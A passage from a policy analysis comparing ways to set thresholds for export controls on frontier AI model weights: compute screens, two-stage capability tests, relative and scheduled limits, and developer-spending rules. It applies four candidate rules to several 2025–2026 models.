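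An export rule could copy this structure. A developer whose model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train could export it freely unless officials had designated it. Above that level, the developer would submit the model for evaluation and need a licence only if the model passed a test such as the one in the specimen entry, which is based on AISI's network range.

The main benefit of a two-stage test is that officials can set the compute limit low. If the limit is too low, the result is extra evaluations, rather than the needless licence applications and perhaps refusals that would follow under a rule based on compute alone. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today. A screen at 10^25 would keep catching it for about 25 months if the compute it needs falls by a factor of three each year, and for about 15 months if it falls by a factor of six.

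Bommasani and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, would use compute at most as an "initial filter". Compute complements evaluations because a developer knows its training compute early enough to prepare for a test. Evaluation results come later, but another laboratory can reproduce them.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that if a rule applies only to models with known dangerous capabilities, a developer can avoid it by not looking for them. The two-stage test also weakens this incentive, because the compute screen triggers testing whether or not the developer wants to know the result.

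The design fails when a dangerous model falls below the screening threshold, because nobody tests it. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons for longer. Ansari's figures are illustrative, not measured, but a gap of that size would put the second model well below the EU's limit. Small models trained on a larger model's outputs could also be dangerous yet fall below the threshold.

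The EU's answer is to let officials designate models, which works for a model that stays on its developer's servers. For exported weights, officials would have to designate the model before the first copy left, and they may not know that it exists. Bommasani and colleagues also cite New York, where companies could decide for themselves whether an AI rule applied to them, and many then showed no visible sign of complying. For the same reason, an export rule would need spot checks of models below the limit.

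### A power to amend that the Commission has not used

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this power as a model of how regulators could revise thresholds quickly. The Commission has said that it could also add further thresholds.

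The European Commission has prepared for a change to its threshold for "systemic" AI models. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its Joint Research Centre coordinated a pool of experts who wrote six reports, including one on training-compute thresholds (*New JRC collection of external scientific reports*, 2025). MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on its plans.

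In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the EU AI Act's training compute threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. It was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the Act's text of 27 July 2026, which includes the amendments legislators had just made to other parts of the Act.

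The Wassenaar members need consensus to change a number. The Commission can change its number without consensus but has not done so either. Article 51 requires it to act "when necessary" but sets no date. Companies also value a stable limit, which gives a regulator a legitimate reason to wait. Delay does less harm in a two-stage test, because an outdated screen mostly sends too many models to the evaluators, although there may be too few evaluators to test them all.

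### Limits that move with other models

A threshold set relative to existing models rises as new models come out, so no official has to revise it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The comparison uses common benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. Brundage and colleagues use a similar definition for their proposed audits, which would cover models and systems no more than a year behind the best.

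The forum wrote its definition to decide who can join, so a borderline applicant loses little if the wording is vague. An exporter with a borderline model needs a definite answer, but she may not have one when she signs a contract, because she can't test the model until its training is finished. The definition also doesn't specify which benchmarks to use, and her model might lead on one set and trail on another. Officials would also have to decide what counts as wide use. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, for example, went only to selected organisations, so it might never raise the threshold for anyone else.

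The twelve-month delay helps her in one respect. Only models already in use in January 2027 can set the bar before January 2028, so she can see a year ahead how high it will be. She would have no such notice under a rule tied to the current leader or to the best open-weight model, because a rival's release could change her model's status overnight. The change would nearly always be in her favour, since raising the bar only removes models from control, but she might spend months on a licence application that a competitor's announcement makes unnecessary.

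For export control, the reference model should be an open-weight one, because a foreign buyer can use a closed model over the internet for a year without obtaining its weights. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to eight months, so a twelve-month rule would keep a model under control for four to eight months after buyers could download an equivalent. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing, the same rule would lift controls on closed models that had no downloadable equivalent.

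If an open-weight reference had set the limit at GLM-5.2's June 2026 score on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5 would have needed a licence. GPT-5.4 would not have needed one, because it only equalled GLM-5.2. Note 2 of the former American entry used a similar comparison but converted the result into training operations. Comparing scores directly avoids that conversion but involves all the problems of running a reliable evaluation.

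A relative threshold depends on a model's rank, which can fall while the model remains just as dangerous. Brundage and colleagues point out that if general capabilities stopped improving, very few systems would remain within a definition based on time. A model that could attack a company's network would eventually leave the controlled group even if it remained just as useful to an attacker. They also note that a specialised system can be dangerous while scoring poorly on general benchmarks, and suggest using several thresholds, including separate ones for particular risks, so that a system is covered if it crosses any of them.

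### Limits that change on a schedule

The drafters of a compute limit could write its future values into the entry. For a limit that starts at 10^26 and falls threefold a year, the formula would be:

L = 10^26 / 3^t

Here t is the number of years since the entry took effect, so the limit would be 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The true rate is uncertain, but an inaccurate formula can still be better than a fixed limit.

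| True annual factor | Compute needed after two years | Error of a fixed limit | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 times too high | 2.3 times too low |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 times too high | None |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 36 times too high | 4 times too high |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 256 times too high | 28 times too high |

The formula has a smaller proportional error than the fixed limit whenever the true factor is above √3, or about 1.7. Most published estimates of the factor are above that.

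A formula would also change the effect of a veto, because once the Wassenaar members had agreed on one, the reductions would happen automatically and a member that wanted to stop them would have to persuade all the others. Russia would presumably foresee this and veto the formula itself, but governments acting together outside Wassenaar could use one.

The drawback is that the limit falls regardless of what other developers publish, so the entry would need an exemption for closed models no better than published ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose measuring progress instead of predicting it. An expert panel would lower the limit when a model reached a given level on a broad set of evaluations with less compute than any earlier model. If the first model to reach that level took 10^26 operations and a later one took 4 × 10^25, the limit would fall to 4 × 10^25. The panel would need to know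 the second figure, which a developer with an unusually efficient method has good reason to keep secret.

A limit set in dollars allows more operations as computing gets cheaper, without any amendment. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and legislators later added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26, or 2.1 × 10^26 if the price of computing fell by a third. This increase helps a government that wants to supervise only the largest projects, but hinders one that wants to keep covering a particular capability.

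An expiry date, as in the American 0Y521 category and Wassenaar's validity notes, is simpler. If the American control on model weights had carried a one-year limit, it would have ended in January 2026 instead of staying in the regulations, unenforced, for ten more months. But an expiry date only removes a bad threshold and doesn't supply a better one, and a government can lose a useful control by overlooking the renewal deadline.

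SB 53, which California passed in 2025, instead requires the state's Department of Technology to report every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether legislators should update the definitions that set its scope. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and applies its strictest rules to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. When reviewing these definitions, the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

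California's department recommends changes on a timetable, but the legislature has to pass them. The European Commission can amend its figure itself but has no timetable for doing so. A rule could combine a timetable with the power to amend by requiring an agency to publish a new figure every six months and applying a formula whenever it failed to do so.

Pressure for uniform rules can also remove useful detail. New York's RAISE Act originally had a minimum computing cost of $100 million and covered distilled models. According to the Center for Data Innovation, legislators removed both provisions in March 2026 and adopted California's language. This gave companies the same definition in two large states, but New York's law no longer expressly covered distillation, one of the main ways to get around a compute limit.

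### Limits on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that spending changes more slowly than the technology and that legislators can follow it more easily. A high threshold also leaves out start-ups. Duties on companies could cover risks that have little to do with any single model, such as poor protection of a secret training method or an employee who sabotages the company's security.

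Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of general measures of company size. They note that small organisations such as DeepSeek can build influential models, and that a threshold based on staff numbers could cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid covering such companies by counting only spending on AI. Their measure could still miss small developers of influential models, because a company could build on other people's open-weight models and methods for much less than $1 billion.

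Spending may still be the better measure for domestic safety rules, but it works poorly for export controls because the exporter may not be the developer. Model weights may be exported by a hosting company, a customer or a firm that has adapted the model, any of which may have spent nothing on AI research. A rule that applied to every model from a large developer would cover even its smallest translation model. If the rule applied only to exports by the developer, others could export the same file without a licence.

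Ball and Ramakrishnan's own comparison of banks and drug companies supports the same conclusion. They say regulating the company makes sense when a bad internal decision can make its product dangerous overnight, as at a bank. A drug that has left the factory usually can't become riskier because of what its maker does next, and regulators approve drugs one by one. Exported weights are more like the drug, because the developer's monitoring and staff checks no longer protect anyone once a buyer has the file. A licensing officer therefore has to judge the file itself.

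Officials could still use spending to decide which companies must keep compute records, report large training runs and give evaluators access. They would then have much of the information they needed by the time anyone applied for a licence.

### Four models under four rules

The following comparison applies four possible rules to real models from 2025 and 2026. The compute rule has a limit of 10^26 operations, and the size rule one trillion total parameters. The capability rule is the specimen entry, which covers a model if it completes AISI's simulated network attack in at least half of its runs. The two-stage rule applies the same test, but only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. None of the rules exempts published weights.

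| | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 4 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Weights | Published | Closed | Closed | Published |
| Training compute | About 3 × 10^24 | About 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | Unconfirmed | Unknown | 1.05 trillion |
| AISI network attack | Unknown | Unknown | 6 of 10 runs | Unknown |
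| **10^26 limit** | Not controlled | Controlled | Unknown | Probably not controlled |
| **Trillion-parameter limit** | Not controlled | Unknown | Unknown | Controlled |
| **Capability limit** | Almost certainly not controlled | Very probably not controlled | Controlled | Unknown |
| **Two-stage test** | Not controlled, no test needed | Test needed, very probably not controlled | Controlled if compute is above 10^25 | Unknown |

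The figure for R1 is calculated from its base model, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and reinforcement learning added only a little to that. The Grok 4 figure is Epoch AI's estimate. The capability test judgements for R1 and Grok 4 are inferred from their release dates, because both came out long before Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack.

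The rules give different results in nearly every case. The compute limit covers Grok 4, which probably could not complete the attack, and the size limit covers Mistral Large 4, which anyone can download. Of the four models, only Mythos Preview has a published result showing that it can complete the attack, but Anthropic has not published its training compute or size.

That gap matters less than it seems for a licence application, because Anthropic knows both figures, but its declaration would be hard to check. If a developer in the same position reported 9 × 10^24 operations, its model would avoid the second stage. An official would need chip records from the companies that supplied the computing power, or the right to test the model regardless of the reported figure.

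The missing compute figure for Mistral Large 4 is a problem for other exporters. With 52 billion active parameters, the model would reach 10^26 operations only after about 320 trillion tokens of ordinary training, which is very unlikely. But it could have reached 10^25, which would take about 32 trillion tokens, since at least one developer has trained a much smaller model on 36 trillion. A German company that has adapted Large 4 for a customer abroad therefore can't tell whether the two-stage rule requires a test. The AI Act obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A similar list for exports would let the company check whether the original model is on it, though the company would still have to account for its own changes.

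Parameter counts are the easiest missing data to obtain. Officials could confirm Grok 4's size as soon as xAI gave them access to the weights.

Missing evaluation results take more work to obtain. An institute can download the weights of R1 and Large 4 and run the test without permission, but for Grok 4 it needs xAI's cooperation or a legal right of access. The European Commission has had such a right under the AI Act since August 2026, but the voluntary American framework of June 2026 lets developers choose whether to give early access. An export rule with a capability stage would have to include a right of access or withhold export permission until the developer had submitted the model.
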